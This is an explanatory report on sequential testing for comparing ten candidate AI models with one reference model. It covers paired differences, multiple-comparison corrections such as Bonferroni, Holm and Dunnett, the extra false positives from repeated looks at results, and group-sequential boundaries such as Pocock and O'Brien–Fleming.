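# Comparing many AI models with a reference model when testing can stop early

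## What is being compared, and what counts as an error

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics in which an analyst examines results as they accumulate and stops once they seem clear, rather than fixing the number of observations beforehand. Abraham Wald and colleagues worked out the theory for industrial quality control during the Second World War, and medical researchers later adopted it for clinical trials. It suits the evaluation of AI models, as it suited factories, because each observation costs money and the answer is often clear well before the last planned observation. In a common form of the problem, an analyst compares several new models, the candidates, with one baseline, the reference model.

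A team that runs one model in a product may have to decide which of ten newer models are better than the current one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a decision that production teams face repeatedly, and adds that training pipelines can produce hundreds or thousands of candidates. The team can err by switching to a model that is no better, which wastes engineering work, or by overlooking a better model and continuing to run a worse one. In an October survey described in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year, and 70% of those put the extra engineering at a few weeks or more.

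### Items and paired differences

An item is one test question or task, and all eleven models answer it. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. On most benchmarks the score is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so a model's average score is its accuracy.

The team wants to compare the models' true scores, which can differ from their averages on the items run so far. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) allows two definitions of a model's true score. It can be the model's average over a fixed list of items, which the models work through in random order, or its average over an unlimited population of similar items, from which the test items are drawn. Under either definition, the items seen so far are only a sample, so a worse model can be ahead by chance.

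Much of that luck comes from how hard the questions are, and giving every model the same questions removes that part. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of one model scoring 50% on this year's school exam and another scoring 60% on last year's. Last year's questions may just have been easier, which could not explain the gap if both models had taken the same exam. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, makes the same point by writing a score as the sum of an overall level, an effect of the model, an effect of the question that all models share, and leftover noise. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same question cancels the question's effect.

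The result of that subtraction, the candidate's score minus the reference model's score on the same item, is the paired difference. Its variance is

Var(candidate) + Var(reference) − 2 Cov(candidate, reference),

so pairing helps whenever the two models tend to find the same items hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended paired differences for language models and worked through a case in which both models' scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Pairing cuts the variance there by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9.

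The saving can be larger on real leaderboards. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between open models and found that the paired calculation needed fewer items than the unpaired one, by a median factor of 2.15. The gain does not always change the conclusion, though. When Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions, pairing reduced the standard error of a typical difference from about 0.016 to 0.013, but five of the fifteen model pairs differed significantly either way.

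With right-or-wrong scoring, the paired difference on an item is +1 when only the candidate is right, −1 when only the reference model is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. Items with a difference of +1 or −1 are called discordant, and only they provide information about which model is better. Let p be the share of items on which only the candidate is right, and q the share on which only the reference model is right. The candidate's true advantage is then p − q, and the variance of the paired difference is p + q − (p − q)². Both can be calculated from p and q without knowing either model's overall accuracy.

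### Ten candidates and one reference model

Suppose the truth about the team's ten candidates is as follows. Each row compares one candidate only with the reference model.

| Candidate | Candidate alone right | Reference alone right | Gap | Discordant items | Share of discordant items the candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 10% | 5 points | 25% | 60% |
| B | 25% | 10% | 15 points | 35% | 71% |
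| Each of the other eight | 10% | 10% | 0 | 20% | 50% |

The team doesn't know any of this in advance and has to learn it from the items. After 100 items, a tied candidate should have won about ten and lost about ten, but the standard deviation of its lead is about 4.5 items. Candidate A's expected lead is only 5 items, with a standard deviation of about 5. If the results of the eight tied candidates were independent, the luckiest would on average be about 6 items ahead of the reference model, which is more than A's expected lead. Candidate B, with an expected lead of 15, is usually easy to pick out. After 1,000 items, A's expected lead is 50, while the standard deviation for a tied candidate is only about 14.

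In the same example, if the reference model and a tied candidate are each right on 70% of all items, ignoring the pairing would raise the variance per item from 0.20 to 0.42. The comparison would then need about twice as many items to be equally precise.

### One null hypothesis per candidate

The null hypothesis for each candidate is that it is no better than the reference model. Of the team's ten null hypotheses, those for A and B are false and the other eight are true. Rejecting a null hypothesis means declaring its candidate better than the reference model.

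A candidate that is no better than the reference wins at most half of the discordant items in the long run. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses this fact to decide when an AI agent that rewrites its own instructions should keep a change. "No better" includes candidates that tie with the reference as well as those that are worse, so the team makes an error if it declares a tied candidate better, even though switching to it would not reduce accuracy.

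A team may also want a new model to be better by some minimum amount. Arviv and colleagues note that a gain of 0.1 points can be statistically significant and still not justify deployment. The team can require a larger gain by changing the null hypothesis to, for example, "no more than two points better". Drug researchers routinely do this when they test several doses against one control group, a problem with the same structure as the team's. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (de la Peña, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds such a margin into its test. The team in this report uses a margin of zero.

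A type I error is declaring a candidate better when its null hypothesis is true. Such a candidate is a false winner. The team chooses in advance how much risk of this error it will accept. This level is called alpha, and here it is 0.05.

The opposite error is to miss a candidate that is better than the reference. Power is the probability of declaring such a candidate better, so A and B each have their own power, and B's is higher under any sensible method. When testing can stop early, power also has to be stated for a particular deadline. When De la Peña and colleagues simulated one method on one moderately effective set of doses, it had reached a positive verdict in 19% of trials by 200 patients per group and in 57% by 500. The lack of a verdict so far is not evidence that a candidate only equals the reference, because after 100 items candidate A will often look just like the eight tied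 candidates.

With ten null hypotheses, "the risk of a type I error" can mean several things. The two most important are the family-wise error rate (FWER), which is the probability of declaring at least one false winner, and the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false winners among the declared winners, counted as zero when there are none. Suppose a method declares A, B and one tied candidate in one run out of ten, and only A and B in the other nine. Its FWER is 10%, since one run in ten contains a false winner. Its FDR is 3.3%, since a third of the winners are false in that one run and none are in the rest. The method therefore meets a 5% limit on the FDR but not on the FWER.

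If all ten candidates were tied with the reference model, every declared winner would be false and the two rates would be equal. But the team cannot know how many candidates are tied, so a useful bound on the FWER must hold for every combination of true and false null hypotheses, which statisticians call strong control.

### Many candidates and many looks

False winners have two separate sources, and coin tosses can illustrate both. A tied candidate wins each discordant item with probability one half, like a fair coin landing heads. Suppose the team declares a candidate better if it wins all of the first 5 discordant items. A tied candidate has a 1 in 32 chance of doing so, or 3.1%. Its chance of winning at least 7 of the first 8 is 3.5%, and its chance of winning at least 9 of the first 11 is 3.3%. Each of these rules, used alone, keeps the chance of a false winner below an alpha of 0.05.

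The team could also apply all three rules, stopping at the first success. A look is an examination of the results so far, after which testing may stop. The probability of an error in at least one of the three looks is 6.3%. This is less than the sum of the three separate probabilities, because a single lucky streak can satisfy more than one rule, but it is over the limit. More looks would increase it.

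Testing more candidates raises the chance of a false winner even with a single look. If the candidates' results are independent, eight tied candidates have a 22% chance of producing at least one false winner under the first rule alone, and a 41% chance with all three looks. Real results are not independent because every candidate is compared with the same reference model on the same items, so an item on which the reference model does badly helps all of them. This overlap usually reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, six uncorrected tests among four tied models produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% if the tests had been independent.

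Correcting for the number of candidates does not correct for checking the results repeatedly. De la Peña and colleagues set a cutoff that accounted for six doses at one final analysis. Used as planned, it gave a false positive in 4.8% of simulated trials. When they applied the same cutoff after every new round of patients from the hundredth onward, the rate rose to 24%.

Correcting for repeated looks does not correct for comparing many candidates. ZayxShawn's rule keeps each candidate's chance of a false win at or below alpha however often anyone looks, but ZayxShawn states that this guarantee applies to each decision, not to a whole run. For the eight tied candidates at 0.05 each, it allows an average of up to 0.4 false winners and an FWER of up to 40%. Arviv and colleagues also correct for repeated looks but, for simplicity, not for comparing many pairs of models. That is reasonable for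 one candidate and one reference model, but not enough for the team with ten candidates.

### When testing ends, and what it is meant to settle

A stopping time is the moment at which testing ends, decided only from what the team has seen so far. Examples are stopping after 1,000 items, at the first look at which some candidate leads by 20 items, or on a hunch based on the results to date. "When A's lead is at its greatest" is not a stopping time, because nobody can tell that a lead has peaked until the remaining results are in. An error guarantee is anytime-valid if it holds at every stopping time, planned or not. Such guarantees usually come from an e-process, a running measure of evidence that an evaluator may check after every item.

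What counts as an error also depends on the team's question. The team asks which candidates beat the reference model, and the right answer is A and B. It could instead have asked whether any candidate does. That question has a single null hypothesis, and rejecting it doesn't identify which candidates are better. De la Peña and colleagues address this kind of question for drug doses, where a "yes" lets a development programme continue, and they point out that identifying an effective dose requires a further layer of testing.

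Finding the best model requires comparing the candidates with each other as well as with the reference model. For B to be the best, it must also beat A and the eight tied models. For a full ranking, Khosravi and Huo set up one null hypothesis for every ordered pair of models, which would make 110 for the team's eleven models.

Having more possible answers does not always require a stricter correction. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) studies how to find the top K models. With eleven models and K equal to 3, there are 165 possible sets, but the method returns a wrong set only if it has first eliminated the right one. Bounding the probability of that single event by alpha is therefore enough.

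## Comparisons with a sample size fixed in advance

The team can avoid the problem of repeated looks by analyzing the results only once, at the end. It chooses the number of items in advance, runs all eleven models on every item, tests each of the ten candidates once against the reference model, and corrects the ten results for multiple comparisons. Sequential methods replace parts of this procedure, and its figures are the baseline for judging their benefits and drawbacks.

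### Testing one candidate

The paired z-test divides a candidate's average paired difference by its standard error, which is the square root of the variance per item divided by the number of items. With a few hundred items, the z of a tied candidate roughly follows the standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.645 about one time in twenty. At an alpha of 0.05, the team therefore declares a candidate better if its z is above 1.645. Statisticians often express the same result as a p-value, the probability that a tied candidate would do at least this well.

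McNemar's exact test uses only the discordant items and treats them as tosses of a fair coin, so it doesn't need the normal approximation. If a candidate wins 143 of 246 discordant items, the p-value is the probability of at least 143 heads in 246 tosses, or 0.0064. If those results came from a test of 1,000 items, the z-test gives 0.0053. The exact test is conservative because it counts the full probability of the observed result. A variant called mid-p counts only half of that probability and gives 0.0054 here. In Kotawala's simulations of 500-item comparisons designed to have 80% power, the exact test had a median power of 76%, compared with 79% for both mid-p and the large-sample version of McNemar's test.

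McNemar's test suits only right-or-wrong scoring. It counts wins and ignores their size, so a model that often wins by a little and sometimes loses by a lot can pass the test despite a lower average score. Khosravi and Huo applied it to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions with graded scores, in 50 random item orders. It produced at least one false conclusion in every order, while the z-test, which compares averages, produced none.

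The team has to choose the number of items before running either test. For candidate A, the true gap is 0.05 and the variance per item is 0.2475. A's z varies around the gap divided by the standard error, and it has an 80% chance of passing the cutoff if that ratio is 0.842 above it. The ratio must therefore be 1.645 + 0.842, which gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.2475 / 0.05² ≈ 612 items.

With 612 items, a candidate has to finish about 20 items ahead of the reference model to pass. Candidate B needs only about 90 items for the same power. Because the formula squares the advantage, a candidate with half of A's advantage and the same share of discordant items would need roughly four times as many items as A.

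Kotawala uses the two-sided form of this formula, with 1.960 in place of 1.645, which would require 777 items for A. A two-sided test can also detect that a candidate is worse than the reference model, but knowing this would not change what the team does, so the one-sided test suits the team better.

The formula depends on guesses about the gap and the share of discordant items, and it works when those guesses are good. Kotawala calculated the required number of questions for three real pairs of models, drew that many at random 1,000 times, and found power between 80% and 83%. Using the wrong variance is a bigger danger than guessing badly. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their scores, a two-sided test needs 1,028 items. Three of the five formulas and calculators that Kotawala tried lead to 515 if the user multiplies their figure for unpaired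 data by one minus the correlation. That shortcut includes the noise in only one model's score, although both scores add noise to the comparison.

### Correcting for ten candidates

The oldest correction, Bonferroni's, divides alpha by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each needs a p-value of at most 0.005, or a z of at least 2.576. The chance of at least one false winner cannot exceed the sum of the candidates' separate chances of being one, so the FWER stays at or below 0.05 however their results depend on each other.

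The stricter cutoff raises the requirement for A to

n = (2.576 + 0.842)² × 0.2475 / 0.05² ≈ 1,156 items,

and the requirement for B to about 170. If the team corrected for ten candidates but kept to 612 items, A's power would fall from 80% to about 46%. Further candidates raise the number of items more slowly. With 100 candidates A would need about 1,690 items, and with 1,000 candidates about 2,220, although every extra candidate also has to answer all of them.

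Sture Holm's 1979 correction gives the same guarantee and never declares fewer winners. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10. If it passes, the team compares the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Until the procedure wrongly declares a tied candidate a winner, all eight tied candidates are still in the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/8. The chance that any of the eight has a p-value that small is at most 0.05. The same argument works for any number of tied candidates. The gain is modest here, since once B has passed, A's cutoff falls only from 2.576 to 2.539, and A needs about 1,130 items.

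The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure of 1995 limits the FDR instead of the FWER. The team sorts the p-values in the same way but compares the smallest with 1 × 0.05/10, the second with 2 × 0.05/10, and so on. The team then finds the last p-value that is below its threshold and declares that candidate and all those before it better. The thresholds rise quickly because the FDR limits the proportion of false winners, so more false winners are allowed when there are more real ones. The standard guarantee requires the results to be independent or to have a suitable kind of positive dependence.

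### Using the overlap between comparisons

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap, as the team's do because they share the reference model. For clinical trials with separate groups of patients, *Making all pairwise comparisons in multi-arm clinical trials without control treatment* (Burnett and Jaki, 2024) gives the correlation between two comparisons that share a group as the variance of the shared group's average divided by the product of the comparisons' standard errors. If all groups have the same size and variance, each average has the same variance v, and the correlation is v/(2v), or one half.

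Testing models on the same items adds further correlations, but the correlation between two candidates' paired differences from the reference model is still one half in the simplest case, where every model's scores have variance V and every pair of models has covariance C. The two differences then have covariance V − C and variance 2V − 2C each. For tied models that are right on 70% of items in the running example, V is 0.21 and C is 0.11, so the correlation is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. It would be higher if the candidates resembled each other more than they resembled the reference model, as ten versions from one training run might. If the covariance between candidates were 0.16 and the other values stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.75.

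Charles Dunnett's test of 1955 uses this overlap. A false winner occurs only if the largest z among the tied candidates passes the cutoff, so Dunnett worked out how that largest z varies when all comparisons share a control. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* illustrates the calculation by simulation with 30 observations per group, where the one-sided cutoff is 1.68 for one comparison, 2.28 for five and 2.49 for ten. With large samples, the cutoff for ten comparisons is about 2.45, compared with Bonferroni's 2.576, and candidate A needs about 1,070 items instead of 1,156. A step-down version, which relaxes the cutoff after each success as Holm's does, reduces this to about 1,050.

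The library wrote its guide for chemistry students who had added one compound to their experiment and found that a result for a different compound was no longer significant. A's result can lose significance in the same way if the team adds an eleventh candidate. Dropping the clearly worse candidates after seeing the results and correcting only for the rest would undo the correction, because any of the ten could have scored well by chance.

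Dunnett's cutoff depends on an assumed correlation between the comparisons. A cutoff calculated for a correlation of one half is stricter than necessary if the true correlation is higher, and too lenient if it is lower. The method of Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf (2005) estimates the dependence from the results themselves. A computer shifts each candidate's average difference to zero, so that all candidates are tied, then resamples the items many times and records the largest z each time. The cutoff is the value that this largest z exceeds in only 5% of resamples. Candidates that pass leave the list, and the computer repeats the calculation for the rest. Each resampled item keeps the results of all the models, which preserves the correlation between them. The guarantee is approximate and improves with the number of items.

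An imagined run of 1,000 items shows how the methods can differ. Candidate B wins 250 items and loses 100, for a z of 8.3. Candidate A wins 143 and loses 103, a slightly smaller margin than its true advantage would suggest, for a z of 2.56. Candidate C, one of the tied candidates, by chance wins 118 and loses 86, for a z of 2.25. The other seven candidates have z values below 1.6.

| Method | z needed by B, A and C | Declared better |
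|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.645 for each | B, A, C |
| Bonferroni | 2.576 for each | B |
| Holm | 2.576, 2.539, 2.498 | B, A |
| Dunnett | 2.45 for each | B, A |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.576, 2.326, 2.170 | B, A, C |

C passes under Benjamini–Hochberg because two stronger candidates loosen its threshold. This is acceptable if the team only wants a shortlist for further testing, but less so if it plans to put every winner into production.

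### Error rates and power in practice

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons for evalstats, an open-source Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations used groups of 3 to 20 models and samples of 15 to 1,000 items. They compared every pair of models, which is more demanding than comparing each model with one reference model. Power here means the chance of finding that the best model differs significantly from every other model.

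| Correction | FWER, right-or-wrong scores | Power | FWER, continuous scores | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Benjamini–Hochberg does not guarantee an FWER of at most 5% once some candidates really are better than the reference, as A and B are. Its good results in both columns don't show this, because the simulations checked error rates with no true differences between the models, and in that case the FDR and the FWER are the same. Among the methods that do control the FWER, power varies by only about two points, so the team's choice between them matters much less than how many items it runs.

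Romano–Wolf is also weak with little data. On real benchmark results, its FWER was 7.8% with ten items, and Arawjo recommends it only with at least 30. For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo also advises against it if any model has fewer than five right answers or fewer than five wrong ones. Neither restriction would affect a team running a thousand items on models of moderate accuracy.

Many public benchmarks are too small for the comparisons people make with them. For each comparison between two models on a benchmark, Kotawala calculated how many questions a two-sided test would need to detect a gap as large as the observed one with 80% power, and called the comparison unresolved if the benchmark had fewer. Of 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps within two percentage points and four of the ten with gaps between two and five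 points. Three of the four benchmarks have between 1,100 and 1,400 questions, roughly what the team needs to detect A's five-point advantage after correcting for ten candidates.

A Bonferroni correction for all 40 comparisons multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11 and raised the number left unresolved to 14. Larger benchmarks do not always help, because the models at the top of a ranking can be very close. On MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten were unresolved.

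An unresolved difference can even be statistically significant. On HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test with 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points. The p-value was 0.049 with the large-sample version of McNemar's test and 0.054 with the exact version. HellaSwag has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably, so it is not surprising that significance depends on which version is used.

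### Looking before the last item

A plan for 1,156 items and eleven models requires about 12,700 answers. Candidate B will often be clearly ahead after a few hundred items, and anyone watching the results will be tempted to stop. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, found the same temptation in medicine. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, 34 had a number of patients set in advance, yet 33 had their results analysed before the end. Of the 38 trials with information on rules for stopping early, 22 had none.

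Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how much such looks raise the risk of a false positive. Pocock reproduces the standard figures for this increase when results are normally distributed. They apply to one comparison between two equally good treatments, with a two-sided test at the 5% level at each of several equally spaced looks.

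| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a closely matching result. In its simulation of a school experiment with 100 looks at the data, one after every ten pupils per group, 37.6% of runs gave a false positive.

The risk of a false positive grows more slowly than the number of looks because neighbouring looks share most of their data. A candidate's z after 1,000 items has a correlation of 0.995 with its z after 1,010, so the second look adds very little risk. The correlation with its z after 2,000 items is only 0.71, so a look at that point adds more. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that testing without limit is certain to produce a false positive eventually, because the z of a tied candidate keeps fluctuating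 and at some point passes any fixed cutoff.

Waiting for a minimum sample size does not prevent excess false positives if that minimum is calculated from the results so far. *Always Valid Inference* tests a policy that many careful analysts would find reasonable. The analyst stops only when the p-value is below 0.05 and a sample-size calculation based on the gap observed so far shows that there are enough data. Under this policy, the false positive rate was more than twice the intended level by 10,000 observations. Chance can inflate the observed gap, and a larger gap reduces the calculated sample size.

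Correcting for several candidates does not correct for repeated looks at the data either, as in the drug-dose simulation by de la Peña and colleagues. Khosravi and Huo measured the effect for simulated AI models. They had six models with the same true accuracy, about 60%, answer 2,000 items, and examined the results after every ten items, 200 times in all. At each look they tested all 30 statements of the form "this model is better than that one" and applied Holm's correction. They repeated the whole evaluation 5,000 times and counted a run as wrong if, at any look, it declared one model better than another.

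| True accuracies of the six models | McNemar's exact test, 200 looks | Paired z-test, 200 looks |
|---|---|---|
| All tied | 30% | 51% |
| Two tied pairs, other models apart | 9.7% | 18% |
| No ties, but some gaps of 0.4 points | 4.6% | 11.7% |

With all six models tied and a single look planned in advance, the same tests were wrong in only 3.3% and 3.6% of runs. Holm's correction was therefore working as intended, and the extra errors came from looking at the data repeatedly. The paper's own method, which allows for any number of looks, was wrong in 1.6% of the runs with six tied models.

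The z-test probably did worse than the exact test because the earliest looks came after so few items. A model that wins five of the first ten items and loses none has a z of about 3, enough to pass even Holm's strictest cutoff for 30 statements. Its exact p-value is 1/32, which is far too large to pass. Using a z-test at early looks therefore adds error from a poor approximation to the error from looking repeatedly.

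The damage also depends on how many models are tied with the reference model and how often someone checks the results. Khosravi and Huo applied Holm's correction with the z-test to 395 real models on six benchmarks, with only six checks at each, and found no false statement in 300 runs. Few of those models were exactly tied, and a test that treats a finite benchmark as a sample from an infinite population becomes too conservative as testing nears the end of the benchmark. The team has less protection because eight of its ten candidates are tied with the reference model.

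Corrections for the number of candidates fail when testing can stop early because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. At such a sample size, a candidate tied with the reference model has a p-value of 0.005 or less at most 0.5% of the time. If the team looks repeatedly and stops when it likes the result, it is in effect using the smallest p-value so far, which falls below 0.005 more often than that. Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg all start from p-values and don't correct for repeated looks. Dunnett and Romano–Wolf don't either, since they calculate how the largest z varies across candidates at one sample size, not how it varies over time.

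By Pocock's figures, an analyst who looks ten times must use a p-value cutoff of about 0.0106 at each look (z of about 2.56) to keep the error rate of a single two-sided comparison at 5%. This is almost the same as the Bonferroni cutoff for ten candidates at one look. If the team looks ten times with the Bonferroni cutoff, each tied candidate's chance of a false win rises from 0.5% to nearly 2.5%, and the expected number of false winners among the eight rises from 0.04 to nearly 0.2. The FWER is somewhat lower than 20% because the candidates' results overlap, but it is still well above the 5% limit.

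The team could instead count every candidate at every look as a separate test. Ten candidates and 200 looks make 2,000 tests, and Bonferroni's correction then requires a z of about 4.06. This restores the guarantee, provided that the team fixes the maximum number of looks beforehand. But A would need about 2,370 items to have 80% power at the last look, twice as many as with no early looks. Much of that increase is unnecessary, because the correction ignores how much data looks ten items apart share.

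## Stopping only at looks planned in advance

In group-sequential testing, the team fixes the number of looks beforehand, then raises the threshold until a tied candidate's chance of passing at least one of them equals alpha. The calculation accounts for how much the overlap between looks limits the risk of a false positive. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that it typically assumes the z values at the different looks jointly follow a normal distribution, with correlations that depend on how much of the planned data each look includes.

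### Where to set the threshold

Pocock's boundary, published in 1977, uses the same threshold at every look, such as the z of 2.56 for ten looks in the previous section. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 whose threshold is a constant divided by the square root of the look's number, so it is very strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end.

The table gives the z needed at each of five equally spaced looks, at the one-sided 2.5% level common in drug trials. A single look would need 1.960. The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming figures come from a set of lecture slides, the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023). The last two columns cover a more flexible method and come from a software manual, the University of Wisconsin's *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996).

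| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Lan–DeMets, O'Brien–Fleming type | Error used so far (Lan–DeMets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 4.877 | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 3.357 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 2.680 | 0.38% |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 2.290 | 1.22% |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.040 | 2.031 | 2.50% |

A candidate's z is its lead, counted in items, divided by a standard deviation that grows with the square root of the number of items. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold for z falls by the same factor as this standard deviation rises, so a candidate needs the same lead at every look. Under Pocock's boundary, the required lead starts small and grows.

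Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier but raises the final threshold, which reduces power. In an example from the Washington slides, a trial with 90% power needs 165 patients per group without early looks. With four looks, it needs 168 per group with an O'Brien–Fleming type of boundary and 195 with a Pocock type. According to the slides, Pocock himself recommends against using his 1977 procedure.

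These figures are maximums, and most trials of an effective treatment stop sooner. The Wisconsin manual gives the chance of stopping at each of five looks for tests with 90% power. Those chances imply that the Pocock type (at the one-sided 5% level) needs about a third less data on average than a single-look test, although its maximum is 20% higher. The O'Brien–Fleming type (at the two-sided 5% level) needs about a quarter less data on average, and its maximum is only 2% higher.

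*Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes Wang and Tsiatis's family of boundaries, which includes both Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's, and extends it from separate looks to continuous monitoring. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes an older, simpler rule by Haybittle and Peto. It sets the p-value threshold at 0.001 for early looks and 0.05 for the last, which keeps the overall error only approximately at 5%. Because the last threshold is much easier to meet, a candidate can fail at the fourth look and then pass at the fifth with weaker evidence.

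Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed the need to fix the number and spacing of looks. Their 1983 method fixes a spending function instead, which states how much of alpha the analyst may have used by the time a given fraction t of the planned data is in. The version that imitates O'Brien and Fleming is

α\*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. The function rises from zero at the start to alpha at the end. At each look, a computer finds the threshold at which a tied candidate's chance of passing for the first time equals the error newly available.

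The thresholds then change with the schedule. The Wisconsin manual gives an example using a Pocock-type function at the one-sided 5% level. Moving the second of five looks from 40% to 50% of the data lowers its threshold from 2.144 to 2.044. The third look, at 60%, now comes so soon after the second that little new error is available for it, so its threshold rises from 2.113 to 2.161. Power stays at about 90%.

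### Ten candidates at five looks

The simplest plan for the team combines a group-sequential boundary with Bonferroni's correction, giving each candidate an alpha of 0.5%. At that level, the Washington slides give a Pocock threshold of 2.986 for all five looks. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold falls from 5.86 at the first look to 2.62 at the fifth. The table compares the plans when each is designed to give candidate A 80% power.

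| | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Items between looks | 275 | 235 |
| Maximum number of items | 1,375 | 1,175 |
| Lead A needs at the first look | about 25 items | about 45 items |
| Lead A needs at the last look | about 55 items | about 45 items |
| Chance that B passes at the first look | 91% | 3% |
| Chance that B passes by the second look | over 99% | 94% |

A single look at the end would need 1,156 items, so the O'Brien–Fleming plan adds very few items even if testing runs to the end. Both plans need far fewer items than treating 200 looks at ten candidates as 2,000 separate tests, which needed about 2,370.

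An early win exaggerates a candidate's advantage. A's true advantage is 5 percentage points, but to pass Pocock's first look it must lead by at least 25 items out of 275, or 9 points, which has about a 9% chance of happening. The team can trust the verdict that A is better and still expect a smaller gain than it observed.

Clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group at several planned looks are called multi-arm multi-stage trials. Wason, Magirr and colleagues (2016) say in *Some recommendations for multi-arm multi-stage trials* that these trials need fewer patients than a series of separate trials. By sharing the reference model across comparisons, the team needs eleven answers per item instead of twenty.

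The shared control makes Bonferroni's correction stricter than necessary, as it does with a single look. *A generalized Dunnett Test for Multi-arm Multi-stage Clinical Studies with Treatment Selection* (Magirr, Jaki and Whitehead, 2012) extends Dunnett's test to any number of treatments and stages. It gives an upper boundary for declaring a treatment better than the control and a lower boundary for dropping it.

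To set the boundaries, the team needs to know which combination of true and false null hypotheses gives the highest FWER. The FWER is highest when all ten candidates tie with the reference model. *A multi-arm multi-stage platform design that allows pre-planned addition of arms* (Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues, 2021) proves this for designs in which treatments can be added later. *Efficient determination of optimised multi-arm multi-stage experimental designs* (Grayling, Wason and Mander, 2017) gives a short proof for a fixed set of treatments.

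A candidate that really is better than the reference model, such as B, cannot be a false winner, so replacing it with a tied candidate adds a chance of error. A worse candidate has a lower z at every look than a tied candidate with the same random error, so replacing it with a tied one makes it more likely to pass and less likely to be dropped before it can pass. Making every candidate tied therefore never lowers the FWER, and a boundary that keeps the FWER at 5% in that case keeps it at or below 5% in all others.

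This leaves only the case where all ten candidates are tied. The team chooses a shape for the boundary, such as Pocock's, and adjusts a single constant until the chance of any winner across all looks is 5%. In a clinical trial, the treatment groups are independent once the control group's results are known. Given those results, the probability that no treatment passes is therefore the product of each treatment's probability of not passing. A computer averages this product over all possible control results.

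AI models that answer the same items are also correlated with each other, so this calculation applies to them only in simple cases, such as the previous section's example, where every pair of models has the same covariance. In that example, Dunnett's single-look cutoff of 2.45 allows each candidate an error of 0.7% instead of 0.5%. Allowing 0.7% would also lower Pocock's five-look threshold from 2.986 to roughly 2.87. Bonferroni's version keeps the higher threshold but doesn't require equal covariances.

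The team must also decide whether to end the whole test at the first winner. Magirr and colleagues assumed that it ends there. Grayling and colleagues also cover tests that continue until every treatment has been decided on, or until a chosen number have won. The FWER limit is the same in each case, because a single false winner counts as an error, but the power differs. If the team stopped at the first winner under the Pocock plan, B would usually end the test after 275 items, when A had only a 9% chance of having passed. A team that wants to find every better candidate should keep testing the others after one wins.

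### Savings on 206 vision-language models

Arviv and colleagues, at IBM, tried group-sequential testing on the Open VLM Leaderboard, which holds results for 206 models that process images as well as text. They replayed the evaluation in batches, using stored answers. Their benchmark gave equal weight to six datasets, with about 14,400 examples in all. They took the first look after 600 examples and another after each further batch of 100, with thresholds from a Pocock spending function.

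They proposed six stopping rules. An evaluation of one model can stop when the confidence interval around its score is narrow enough, when the score is clearly above or below a required level, or when more examples would add little precision. A comparison of two models can stop when the difference between them is significant, when their scores are within a chosen margin of each other, or when a worthwhile difference has become unlikely.

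| Task | When testing stopped | Share of the examples used |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating one model's score | Interval of ±3 points | About 15% |
| | Interval of ±2.5 points | 20% |
| | Interval of ±2 points | About 30% |
| | Interval of ±1.5 points | About 50% |
| | More examples add little precision | 56% |
| Comparing two models | Significant difference, gap above 2 points | Usually 40% or less |
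| | Significant difference, gap below 1.2 points | Typically all |
| Deciding whether to replace a model | New model at least 2 points better, or unlikely to be | 63% on average |
| Ranking five strong models | Significant difference, or within 2 points | 60% |

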